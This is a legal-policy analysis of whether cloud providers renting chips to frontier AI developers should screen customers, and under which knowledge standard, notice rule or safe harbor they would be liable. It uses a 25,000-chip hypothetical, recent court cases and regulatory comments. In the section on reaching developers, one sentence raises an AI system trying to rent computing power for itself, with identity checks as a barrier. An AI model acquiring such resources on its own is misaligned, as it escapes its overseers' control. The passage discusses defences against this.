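Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to keep code and data secret while proving certain facts about them, might eventually allow closer checks. A developer could prove that it had run a specific safety test and obtained a certain result without showing the model to its cloud company. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use. The proof would also cover only the test, so someone would still have to decide whether the test was good enough to satisfy the law.

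A regulator is better placed to make that decision than a company that earns money from the customer. It could then tell providers which developers had permission to train large models, or which ones they must stop serving. Banks already do something similar when they check a customer's name against a sanctions list without having to judge whether the person deserves to be on it. But neither the state laws nor Order 14409 requires developers to obtain approval before training a model. A law requiring cloud companies to serve only compliant developers would first have to create an official record of compliance for them to check.

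## Which knowledge standard could work for AI suppliers?

Without an official record of compliance, a cloud company has to learn of a customer's violation some other way. The law must then specify how much the company has to know before it is liable.

Suppose a law forbids developers to train a frontier model until they have filed a safety report, and makes anyone who assists a violation liable if they have the required state of mind. The laws of California and New York do neither. A cloud company rents 25,000 chips to a developer that has not filed its report, and the following happens:

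- **Day 1:** Training begins. Nobody at the cloud company has asked about the report.
- **Day 30:** A journalist reports that the developer never filed it.
- **Day 32:** The developer's account manager at the cloud company reads the article and does nothing.
- **Day 60:** The regulator notifies the cloud company in writing that the developer has not filed and is breaking the law.
- **Day 116:** Training ends.

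### When does the company become liable?

Under the intent standard in *Cox*, the company is never liable on these facts. Cox won despite receiving more than 163,000 notices (Heitner Legal, *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). A regulator's notice is more reliable than a private one, but it still proves only that the company knew.

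If the law requires actual knowledge, the company becomes liable when it keeps the chips running after Day 60. From Day 32 the account manager knows that a journalist has made an accusation, but not that it is true. If she had phoned the developer and its lawyer had admitted the violation, the company would have had actual knowledge that day. This would be so even if she hadn't told her boss, because American law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn while doing their jobs.

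The test in section 772.1 of the export rules is awareness of a high probability. Whether the account manager met it on Day 32 depends on the article's sources. She probably did if the journalist quoted a regulator confirming that it had no report on file, but probably didn't if the only source was an anonymous competitor.

Within a few days of Day 32, the company is probably reckless, which is the minimum standard for liability under section 20(e) of the Exchange Act. A credible accusation against a customer is a serious risk, and the account manager consciously disregarded it. If she had asked the developer and received a filing receipt that looked genuine, the company would not have been reckless, even if the receipt was forged.

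Under a "should have known" standard, the company could be liable from Day 1 if a careful provider would have asked for proof of filing before renting out 25,000 chips. Otherwise it would become liable soon after Day 30, even if the account manager never saw the article, because a careful provider would follow the news about one of its largest customers.

The table also applies four tests of whether each standard would work in practice.

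| Standard | Liable from | Does it reward ignorance? | Can a regulator prove it? | Pressure to drop lawful customers | Must the supplier judge compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Never, on these facts | No, but it gives no reason to inquire | Rarely | Very low | No |
| Actual knowledge | Day 60 | Strongly | Easily after a notice, rarely before | Low | Hardly, if the regulator has decided |
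| High probability | Day 32 if the article is well sourced, otherwise Day 60 | Partly | With difficulty before a notice | Moderate | Yes |
| Recklessness | Soon after Day 32 | Partly | If records show who read the article | High | Yes |
| Should have known | Day 1, or soon after Day 30 | No | Yes, if the court can tell what a careful provider would do | Highest | Yes, even before any warning |

### Ignorance and proof

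An actual-knowledge standard rewards ignorance most. On Day 32, phoning the developer could only hurt the company's legal position, because a confession would make the company liable 28 days sooner and nothing would change if the developer was innocent. The rule on willful blindness would not cover an account manager who is merely too busy to think about the accusation.

The high-probability and recklessness standards make it riskier to ignore the article, but a company can still benefit from never seeing it, for example by not asking its account managers to follow the news. Only a "should have known" standard removes this advantage. Under an intent standard, knowing about violations doesn't hurt the company, so it has no reason to avoid learning about them or to look for them.

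A regulator can easily prove that it delivered a notice, but proving what an account manager thought on Day 32 is much harder and may require her messages, her browsing records and her colleagues' testimony. Under the high-probability standard, a court must also decide how likely she thought the violation was.

A "should have known" standard avoids these questions but requires a court to decide what a careful provider would have done. Cloud companies have no settled practice of asking for safety filings, so the court would have little to compare the provider's conduct with. By the time it rules, the court will also know that the accusation was true, which may make the article seem more convincing than it was when it was published.

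### Would the company drop a lawful customer?

The article might be wrong, and the cloud company would bear only part of the loss from overreacting to it. At $2 per chip-hour, the developer pays $1.2 million a day, or about $100 million for the 84 days left after Day 32. Suppose the cloud company would keep a fifth of that, $20 million, as profit, but would owe a $200 million penalty if it kept serving the developer and the accusation was true.

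The company would then do better to cut off the developer whenever it thought the chance of a violation was above 10% ($20 million ÷ $200 million). It might therefore drop a customer that was almost 90% likely to be obeying the law. If another customer was waiting for the chips, dropping the developer would cost the company even less. But the developer could lose its whole training run.

Under a recklessness standard, the company can often avoid this choice by investigating, if the developer can show it convincing evidence. Under a "should have known" standard, it can never be sure a court will consider its investigation good enough. Intent and actual knowledge standards put little pressure on lawful customers because the company can safely ignore the article.

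### Can the company judge compliance?

It may be harder to tell whether a developer had to file a report than whether it filed one. If the duty depends on how much computing goes into a single model, the cloud company's billing records may not show whether the duty applies. An account manager might know that the developer had not filed but honestly, and wrongly, believe that it didn't have to. A legislature would need to specify whether such a mistake excuses the company.

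If the developer had filed a report that misrepresented its safety tests, the cloud company would have almost no way to tell. A stricter knowledge standard would increase the penalty for guessing wrong without helping the company detect the misrepresentation.

Recklessness is therefore a reasonable standard for facts that a cloud company can interpret, such as payments from a sanctioned firm or an owner who turns out to be a front man. For safety filings, the law should wait for the regulator's decision. An actual-knowledge standard usually has that effect, but it also rewards the company for learning nothing before Day 60. A legislature can avoid that by making the notice the trigger.

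### What if a notice fixes the date?

Under a notice rule, the cloud company would break the law if it kept serving the developer after the regulator told it to stop. Nobody would have to prove what its employees had read or believed. Sanctions law similarly uses a public list of people whom American companies may not deal with.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau uses several kinds of notice, some much milder than a ban. BIS (2024) explains what each one requires.

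| Notice | What it tells a company | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | Certain foreign companies may be diverting goods | Check dealings with them for red flags |
| Project Guardian request | Watch for a particular customer or product inquiry | Refuse or suspend the order and contact BIS |
| "Red flag" letter | A customer may already have broken the rules with the same type of item | Resolve the concern before filling another order |
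| "Is informed" letter | Certain transactions now need a license | Get the license first |
| Public list | A named party is subject to restrictions | Obey the restrictions, whether or not BIS has written to the company |

BIS can name many suspects in letters to companies. In 2024 it sent some companies letters that named 700 foreign suppliers it said were buying sensitive goods and sending them to Russia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024).

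When a company receives a "red flag" letter, BIS treats it as knowing there is a high probability that a violation may occur, even though the letter does not prove one. The company should then look for positive evidence that the customer has stopped breaking the rules, and record how it reached its decision. If it goes ahead without resolving the concern, BIS will treat that as a reason to increase any later penalty.

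An AI regulator could copy this approach. A few days after the article, the regulator could warn the cloud company that it had no report from the developer on file and require the company to ask the developer for a receipt. If the developer had none, the regulator could order the company to stop service. The account manager would then not have to judge whether the article was accurate.

A notice rule does not cover the period before the notice. By Day 60, the developer has finished about half its training run. The regulator must also know which company is renting chips to the developer, so the rule works best if cloud companies already have to keep customer records and share them with officials.

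A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so the developer could move its half-trained model to another provider. A public list would bind every provider, though the developer might return through a shell company.

The law should probably let only a regulator send a binding notice. If anyone could send one, a rival could interrupt a competitor's training run with a false accusation.

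### What is a listed developer owed?

An order to stop serving a developer could ruin it, so the Constitution limits how the government may issue one. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding alcohol sales to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that the government should first have given her notice and a chance to be heard. The posting had damaged her reputation and taken away a legal right, which lawyers call "stigma-plus". A list of developers that cloud companies must not serve would probably harm those developers in both ways.

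In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The listing barred Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, from certain government contracts and grants. The court held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing, before making a final decision.

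The Pentagon argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their owners or move assets into new entities. The court accepted that the government can sometimes act before warning a company, but only if it shows a particular need. It saw no such need here, since Hesai is publicly traded and had already been on the list. The Pentagon's argument would be stronger against an obscure shell company that could disappear within days than against a well-known developer that missed a filing.

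The court also refused to excuse the error just because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the result. But it decided only what process Hesai was owed, not whether the company belonged on the list.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates why a chance to reply matters. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, his announcement would have stopped any cloud company with a military contract from renting chips to Anthropic.

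In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. The department's main concern was that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it. The judge found that the company could readily have corrected this mistake if the department had asked.

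The threat also affected companies that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic submitted evidence that several law firms had suggested to military contractors that they might do best to reconsider their relationship with it. Suppliers may respond similarly to an official accusation by cutting off a developer before anyone has tested the evidence, even if the order is invalid.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a different statute, the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. That statute normally requires an agency to give notice before it excludes a company, except in urgent national security cases. The majority gave the department more deference because the decision involved national security.

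The judges also disagreed about what makes a company a supply chain risk. The majority held that it depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", while Judge Henderson, in dissent, would have required deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading could turn ordinary contract terms into a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

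A list for AI suppliers would be safer if it depended on a fact that a developer can quickly disprove, such as a missing filing, rather than on a prediction about risk. The list would be harder to use to punish a critic, and a hearing would take less time. In the hypothetical, the regulator could give the developer ten days after the article to produce a receipt and still notify the cloud company well before Day 60.

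### Liability without knowledge, with a defense

In the United Kingdom, a company is liable for failing to prevent certain crimes unless it had reasonable procedures against them. Its liability does not depend on what its managers knew. Reddy, Nida and colleagues trace this approach to the Bribery Act 2010 and a 2017 law on helping others evade tax. It has also covered fraud since September 1, 2025.

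An organization commits the UK offense of failure to prevent fraud if an employee, agent or other "associated person" commits a specified fraud for its benefit and the organization had no reasonable procedures to prevent it (Home Office, *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA*). Prosecutors do not have to show that managers ordered the fraud or knew about it. The organization must prove that its procedures were reasonable (Morrison Foerster, *UK Government Publishes Guidance for Companies*) or that it was unreasonable to expect it to have any (Mondaq, *Failure to prevent fraud reasonable procedures guidance published*). The fine has no upper limit (Foot Anstey, *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence*).

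The fraud offense applies only to organizations that meet two of three tests: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A cloud company that rented out 25,000 chips all year at $2 an hour would have a turnover of about $438 million. If it owned the chips, it would probably meet the first two tests even with few employees.

The offense would not cover the hypothetical, because the developer is a customer. Wiggin's *Failure to prevent fraud under the ECCTA* lists the people whose fraud counts: employees, agents, subsidiaries and others who perform services for the organization or on its behalf. Buying the organization's services does not put a customer in any of these groups.

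But according to HSF Kramer, a cloud company could be liable for an employee's fraud if it was intended to benefit a customer the employee serves on the company's behalf. British prosecutors might have a case if the account manager falsified usage records to help the developer deceive its investors and the fraud had a sufficient connection to the UK.

The 2017 tax law is a closer model because it concerns companies whose staff help others break the law. An AI version could make a cloud company liable if an employee deliberately helped a developer hide a training run, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent this. This would give providers a reason to supervise sales staff who want to keep a large customer. It would not apply if an account manager only ignored an article.

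A broader law could treat every large customer as an associated person. The cloud company would then be liable from Day 1 unless it proved that it had taken reasonable steps, such as asking for a filing receipt before training began and following up on the article. A company that never asked would usually have no defense, so staying ignorant would not help it. The burden of proof would fall on the company, which has the records.

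The case for this broader version is weaker than the case for the British offenses. An employer can train, supervise and dismiss its employees, and the fraud offense applies only if the offender meant to benefit the employer or its clients. A cloud company has much less control over its customers, and its only gain from a customer's missing safety report may be continued rental fees.

Companies would also struggle to know what counts as reasonable. The Home Office needed 44 pages of guidance on the offense of failing to prevent fraud, a crime companies have long dealt with, and that offense has been in force for only fifteen months. Until an AI regulator issued clear guidance, providers facing large fines might refuse to serve small or foreign developers as a precaution. If the guidance was too detailed, providers might follow it mechanically, as many banks do with their customer checks.

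### Protection for suppliers that verify and report

A safe harbor would make the required steps clearer. For example, it could protect a cloud company that identified its customer's owners, confirmed the safety filing with the regulator, reported any credible accusation within a few days, and stopped service when the regulator ordered it to.

In the hypothetical, the company would have discovered before Day 1 that the report was missing. Checking with the regulator would have exposed a forged receipt, and the company would have been protected if the regulator had confirmed the filing by mistake. On Day 32, the account manager would only have had to pass the article on, without judging whether it was true.

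The value of a safe harbor depends on how much liability a company faces without it. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most internet companies to keep following the copyright safe harbor after *Cox* for extra protection. But those companies had already built their compliance systems, and a cloud company liable only for intentional help would have little reason to build one.

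Under an actual-knowledge standard, a safe harbor could be unattractive to a company. A company that asks nothing is already safe until Day 60, while checking might uncover the violation sooner. A safe harbor therefore works better with a recklessness or "should have known" standard, under which a company that does nothing risks liability.

A smaller reward is also possible. If a company voluntarily gives BIS information in response to a Project Guardian request, BIS lowers the company's penalty in a later case, even one about unrelated conduct. This avoids complete immunity, but it is a weaker incentive to report because the company may never face a penalty.

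The safe harbor would need an exception for a provider that knows its customer is breaking the law. Otherwise, a provider could complete the checks, help the customer hide the violation and still claim protection. The exception would bring back disputes about what the provider knew, though they should be less common if the regulator answers reports quickly.

Slow replies from the regulator are the most serious practical problem. If the account manager reported the article on Day 32 and the regulator did not reply until Day 60, the company would earn about $34 million from the developer while protected from liability. The law could make the protection expire after ten days unless the regulator renewed it, but the company might then cut off a lawful developer because the regulator was too busy to renew it. If the protection lasted until the regulator replied, a noncompliant developer might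 finish training before an overworked regulator responded.

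## Should infrastructure providers have to screen frontier AI customers?

A notice rule or a safe harbor is worth designing only if the law should involve suppliers at all. Legal scholars study this question as gatekeeper liability. Most of their work concerns accountants, lawyers and banks whose clients deceive investors, but the reasoning also applies to companies that rent out chips.

### When should the law rely on a gatekeeper?

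Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalize people who neither commit misconduct nor mainly benefit from it, but might be able to prevent it. He set four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
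4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A foreign military laboratory that rents chips through a shell company meets the first condition because American courts can seldom punish it, but a well-known California developer probably does not. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with a $100 million training run, but the legislature could raise it without involving infrastructure providers.

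Cloud companies have good reasons to check whether a customer can pay, but gain little from learning that it skipped a safety report. They could afford to trace the owners of their few largest customers, but not to judge each customer's safety tests. Whether refusing to serve a developer would reliably prevent a violation depends on where else it can get computing power.

Even if all four conditions hold, a gatekeeper rule must still be better than the alternatives. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that such a rule is justified only if adding it to wrongdoers' own liability deters misconduct more cheaply than other arrangements, which it says is very difficult to show.

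### Could strict liability drive lawful customers away?

Suppose a law made cloud companies pay $200 million for every noncompliant developer they served, however careful they had been. Suppose also that these companies have 1,000 large customers between them and expect five to be noncompliant, but cannot tell which five. To cover the expected $1 billion in penalties, they would have to charge each customer an extra $1 million.

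A developer with a $140 million training run could absorb that, but a start-up that spends $2 million a year on chips might leave. If 500 lawful customers left, the other 500 would have to pay $2 million each, and more of them would leave. The five violators have the most reason to stay, because lawful customers are helping to pay for their violations. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that strict liability could unravel a market this way. The danger is smaller if gatekeepers can identify the violators among their clients, because they can then refuse them or charge them more.

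Cloud companies could protect start-ups by basing the charge on how much computing each customer uses. Lawful frontier developers would then pay most of the cost of other developers' violations, which would give them another reason to buy their own chips.

Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, defended a modified form of strict liability for securities gatekeepers. Gatekeepers could not avoid liability by showing that they had checked carefully, but each could limit its share of the client's damages to a percentage it disclosed in advance. If cloud companies accepted 5% in the example above, the extra charge would fall from $1 million to $50,000. Courts would not have to decide whether a provider had been careful enough. But 5% of the maximum fine under SB 53 is only $50,000 in total, which is too little to persuade a cloud company to investigate its customers.

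### Do a few companies control access to computing power?

One practical argument for a screening duty is that there are few suppliers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud hold two-thirds of the cloud market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), so a regulator could cover most rented computing by inspecting three companies. Providers can also cut off access to rented chips at any time, which is one reason Egan and Heim prefer screening to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They think a ban would encourage China to develop its own technology or find access elsewhere.

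However, a developer with enough money can buy its own chips, and a screening duty might encourage it to. Friedman (2024) reports in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* that Amazon Web Services told the Commerce Department the 2024 proposed rule could push customers toward foreign providers and less secure on-premises hardware. The argument is plausible, although Amazon has a commercial interest in it. If wealthy developers bought their own hardware, screening would apply mainly to those that cannot afford a data center, and some of the most capable developers would escape it.

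A screening duty would also make the government depend on the market concentration that *How to Regulate the Cloud* describes as an obstacle to competition and innovation. Amazon can easily pay for a compliance department, but most members of the i2Coalition, which opposed the 2024 rule, are small or medium-sized businesses. A high computing threshold would spare most of them, since few small companies can supply the computing power for a frontier training run.

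Foreign providers are harder to regulate. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the two executive orders behind the rule gave the Commerce Department no authority over them. The proposal also exempted foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. They supported identity checks but wanted the department to delay requiring reports on AI training until allied countries had adopted similar rules. Otherwise, they warned, both lawful and malicious developers might move abroad.

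American chips give the US government some influence over foreign data centers, as the November 2026 export rule shows. Egan and Heim cite DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to sell the best American chips only to buyers that accept minimum AI standards. This could bring foreign cloud companies into a screening scheme, but only while they have no good substitute for American chips.

### Does a large order justify less confidentiality?

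A provider would almost certainly notice an order for 25,000 chips. The dispute is over what it should tell the government about the customer. Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that the Commerce Department received nearly 500 comments on its 2024 proposal. Civil-liberties groups and the cloud industry shared an objection based on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids cloud companies that serve the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

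The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, argued that the proposed reports on AI training would force providers to break this law. It did not think that collecting and keeping identity records was illegal, but it worried that customers might have to send copies of passports, green cards or birth certificates to prove that they were American, and that providers would probably keep the copies in case of an audit. It wanted providers to destroy the copies promptly after checking them. The Global Network Initiative, which also campaigns for privacy and free expression online, warned that governments could demand the stored records and hackers could steal them.

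The legal objection is strong if an agency writes the rule alone, but Congress could create an exception to its own statute. The privacy objection depends mainly on who has to identify themselves. The Center for Democracy & Technology was especially concerned about journalists and dissidents, who might rent a small server but would never rent 25,000 chips. A duty limited to frontier-scale customers would not apply to them.

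Parts of the industry could accept a screening duty. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, said that know-your-customer rules could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models, and suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. It also wanted providers to keep records for at most 90 days instead of two years, and opposed the proposed criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

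Egan and Heim note that Microsoft proposed know-your-customer checks for AI in 2023. Its filing on the 2024 rule objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The two positions are consistent because the 2024 rule covered every account.

Even with a high threshold, providers could not supply everything the proposed rule required. Several trade groups made this point in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), and BSA added that many contracts forbid providers from looking at customers' data. If a law required details of a customer's training or security, providers would have to get them from the customer, who could lie.

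### What does cutting off a developer prevent?

A provider can stop a training run by closing the developer's account, whereas a fine imposed a year later cannot. Stopping the run is valuable if it would have produced something that nobody else could get, but less so if the developer can download a model that is nearly as capable.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched a given open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, this lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese, and 177 days for the best American one, Ergo. Several earlier open-weight flagships were about two to six months behind when they were released. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

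These figures suggest that refusing one developer would often delay its access to a given level of capability by only a few months. But both measures compare general performance, and a downloadable model could be much further behind in a particular dangerous skill. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer. A delay of a few months may be long enough to fix software that a new model can attack, but it would not stop the capability from spreading.

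Small-scale misuse would continue even if providers screened frontier customers. Feldgoise and Dohmen mention criminals who used Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, in cyberattacks. Such users do not need a frontier cluster, so no plausible screening threshold would catch them. Feldgoise and Dohmen suggest that monitoring how cloud customers run dangerous models might be more precise than monitoring how they train them, if the technology allowed it. Providers would then have to see much more of their customers' work.

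The availability of open-weight models is a weaker objection to screening if the law is meant to make every frontier developer report its safety tests. A developer that skips its report has still broken the law, regardless of which models other people can download.

### Can regulators reach developers without help?

The case for screening is strongest where the government cannot identify or punish the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to pass the bill so that export-control officials could stop foreign adversaries from using advanced chips through the cloud. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also supports giving officials this authority but calls the Senate bill's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of an AI system trying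 to rent computing power for itself. Requiring providers to confirm that each customer is a real legal entity might stop it.

CCIA (2024) replied that determined customers would evade identity checks with stolen identities, hijacked accounts or false internet addresses. It cited a presidential advisory committee's warning that such rules could expand the market for identity fraud. This criticism applies more to small accounts that hackers open online than to negotiated contracts for 25,000 chips. However, evidence from banks suggests that a shell company with a plausible front man could still pass a routine check.

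None of this helps much with a large American developer, since the regulator already knows where its offices are. If that developer breaks a safety law, the regulator can demand its records and fine it directly. Involving its cloud provider would add little to this except a way to stop the violation quickly.

### Would cloud companies treat investments and rivals fairly?

Unlike banks, cloud companies often compete with the customers they would screen, and some also own shares in them. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission, the AI Now Institute (2023), which studies the power of technology companies, listed early arrangements between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Google and Anthropic. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, asked the commission to find out whether cloud companies let customers run outside models on their AI infrastructure or reserved it for their own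 models. Amazon, which made Ergo, now competes with its AI customers too.

A provider that partly owns a developer has a reason to accept weak explanations from it, because the provider would lose rent and its stake would fall in value if it cut the developer off. If the provider cuts off a rival, it still loses rent but may gain customers for its own model. It could use an unclear filing as an excuse to delay the rival's training run. Antitrust law might punish this, but the provider would say that it was only obeying the screening law.

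Screening would also reveal competitors' plans to cloud companies that develop their own models. If a provider had to ask what a training run was for and when it would finish, it could learn when a rival meant to release a new model. The law should at least require the provider to keep these answers from staff who build or sell its own models.

Van Loo (2020) argues in *The New Gatekeepers* that making companies enforce the law against other companies gives useful help to regulators with few resources, but that a badly designed scheme would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A provider has less room for favoritism if it must explain its decisions to a regulator who can overrule them.

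As another safeguard, the Center for AI Policy, which advocated for AI safety laws, wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of cases every year showing how it had treated real customers. Its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) complained that the proposed rule concentrated on providers' written procedures and did little to check whether providers followed them. Officials could use the samples to compare how a provider treated companies it had invested in with how it treated its rivals.

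One company's bias might matter less if several suppliers checked the same developer. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticizes earlier scholars for studying gatekeepers one at a time, since the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a deal provide interlocking protection. A chip seller, a landlord and a cloud company could similarly notice different warning signs. But if each assumes that another has checked the developer, none of them may do it.

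### How many flags would be correct?

Even an unbiased provider will flag many lawful customers if violations are rare. Take the 1,000 large customers again, five of them noncompliant. Suppose a screen catches 90% of noncompliant customers and wrongly flags 5% of lawful ones:

- Correct flags: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False flags: 995 × 0.05 = about 49.8
- Total: about 54, of which only 8% are correct

If providers cut off everyone they flagged, they would stop four or five violators and about 50 lawful developers. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that a computing threshold set too low would flag more models than anyone could review, while one set too high would miss smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

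A narrower screen helps only if violators are concentrated among the customers it covers. The table compares the original screen with two scenarios for a screen that covers only the 50 largest customers. In one scenario, four of the five violators are among those 50. In the other, violators are no more common among the largest customers than among the rest, so the 50 include an average of 0.25 violators.

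| | All 1,000 customers | Largest 50, with four violators | Largest 50, with violators spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| False flags | 49.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 61% | 8% |
| Violators missed, including those below the threshold | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The middle column is realistic for a law that applies only to the largest training runs, because a customer below the threshold usually cannot break that law, though a developer that splits a run between providers could. The last column is more realistic for smuggling or military research, which may need far fewer chips than a frontier model. A threshold designed for safety laws would therefore work badly for export controls.

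Providers can also improve the result by investigating before they act. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the 54 flags to about 6.5, of which four would be correct. The two checks would probably share some mistakes, since a forged ownership document might pass both. But asking 50 lawful developers for another document harms them much less than switching off their chips.

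### What are the alternatives?

Screening is one of several ways to act against a noncompliant developer.

| Approach | Who decides that the developer has broken the law? | What happens to its computing power? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening with a duty to refuse | The cloud company, at least at first | The provider withholds it | False flags and conflicts of interest |
| Direct regulation | The regulator | It usually continues | Hidden or foreign developers may ignore the law |
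| Licensing | The regulator, before training | It never starts without a license | Lawful developers have to wait |
| Reporting without refusal | The regulator, after a report | It continues during the inquiry | Training may finish first |
| Court-ordered cutoff | A judge | It stops when the order takes effect | Someone must first find the violation |

**Direct regulation** covers developers that own their data centers, and it leaves the judgment to officials. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes one such bill, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency access to them at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to give access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. That minimum is a twelfth of what the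 developer in the 25,000-chip example spends on computing power each day, so a court would probably have to impose a much larger fine to deter a large company.

The bill regulates the release of models and would not stop a dangerous training run. The law firm King & Spalding thinks it is unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends. Leading AI companies have proposed a private regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American securities brokers. This regulator could inspect developers directly, but it would depend on the industry it regulated.

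Safety advocates have supported direct reporting as well as screening. In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy backed a proposed rule that would have required developers to report quarterly on their most powerful models, and asked Congress to authorize it explicitly. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that the government also accept voluntary reports from companies' staff and from outsiders. An employee who knows that a safety test failed is a much better source than a cloud company that can see only how many chips the developer used.

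Licensing would let cloud companies simply check whether a customer has a license for the run. Warner's bill does not go that far, because developers could release a model without approval. A licensing agency would need enough experts to assess each plan before training, and every week of delay would cost lawful developers money. The agency would also have to decide what to do when a developer changed its plans mid-run. Licensing is easier to justify for a handful of very large runs than for 1,000 customers.

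**Reporting a suspicious customer without refusing service** does less harm when the suspicion is wrong, because the customer keeps its chips. The proposed Cloud Security Act would let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) explains that existing law generally prevents companies from giving the government customer records, so a provider that reports a customer takes a legal risk. Gottheimer's office calls the reports voluntary, but his co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, says in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that the bill "will require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities.

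BSA proposed a version that would reveal less to the provider. Foreign customers that used more than the threshold amount of computing would notify the government themselves, and the cloud company would only check that they had done so. This would avoid most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act and keep a developer's plans from its competitors. A dishonest customer could send a false notification, but the government would at least know whom to investigate.

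With **a court-ordered cutoff**, a judge rather than a competitor decides whether the developer loses service. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction against a company also binds anyone who receives notice of it and is "in active concert or participation" with that company. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), record companies had obtained an order against the operators of a pirate music site. CloudFlare, which provided internet services to the site, argued that its services were passive and that the site would stay online without them. A federal judge in New York held that the order covered CloudFlare because it had kept serving the operators after learning of the order.

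A cloud company that kept training a developer's model after such an order would have an even weaker excuse, because the training would stop without its machines. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order before the developer can respond, then hold a hearing within days.

Courts can act only on violations that someone brings to them. A court order, like a regulator's notice, would therefore work best alongside a duty to identify large customers and keep records. That duty would not require the cloud company to refuse anyone on its own judgment.
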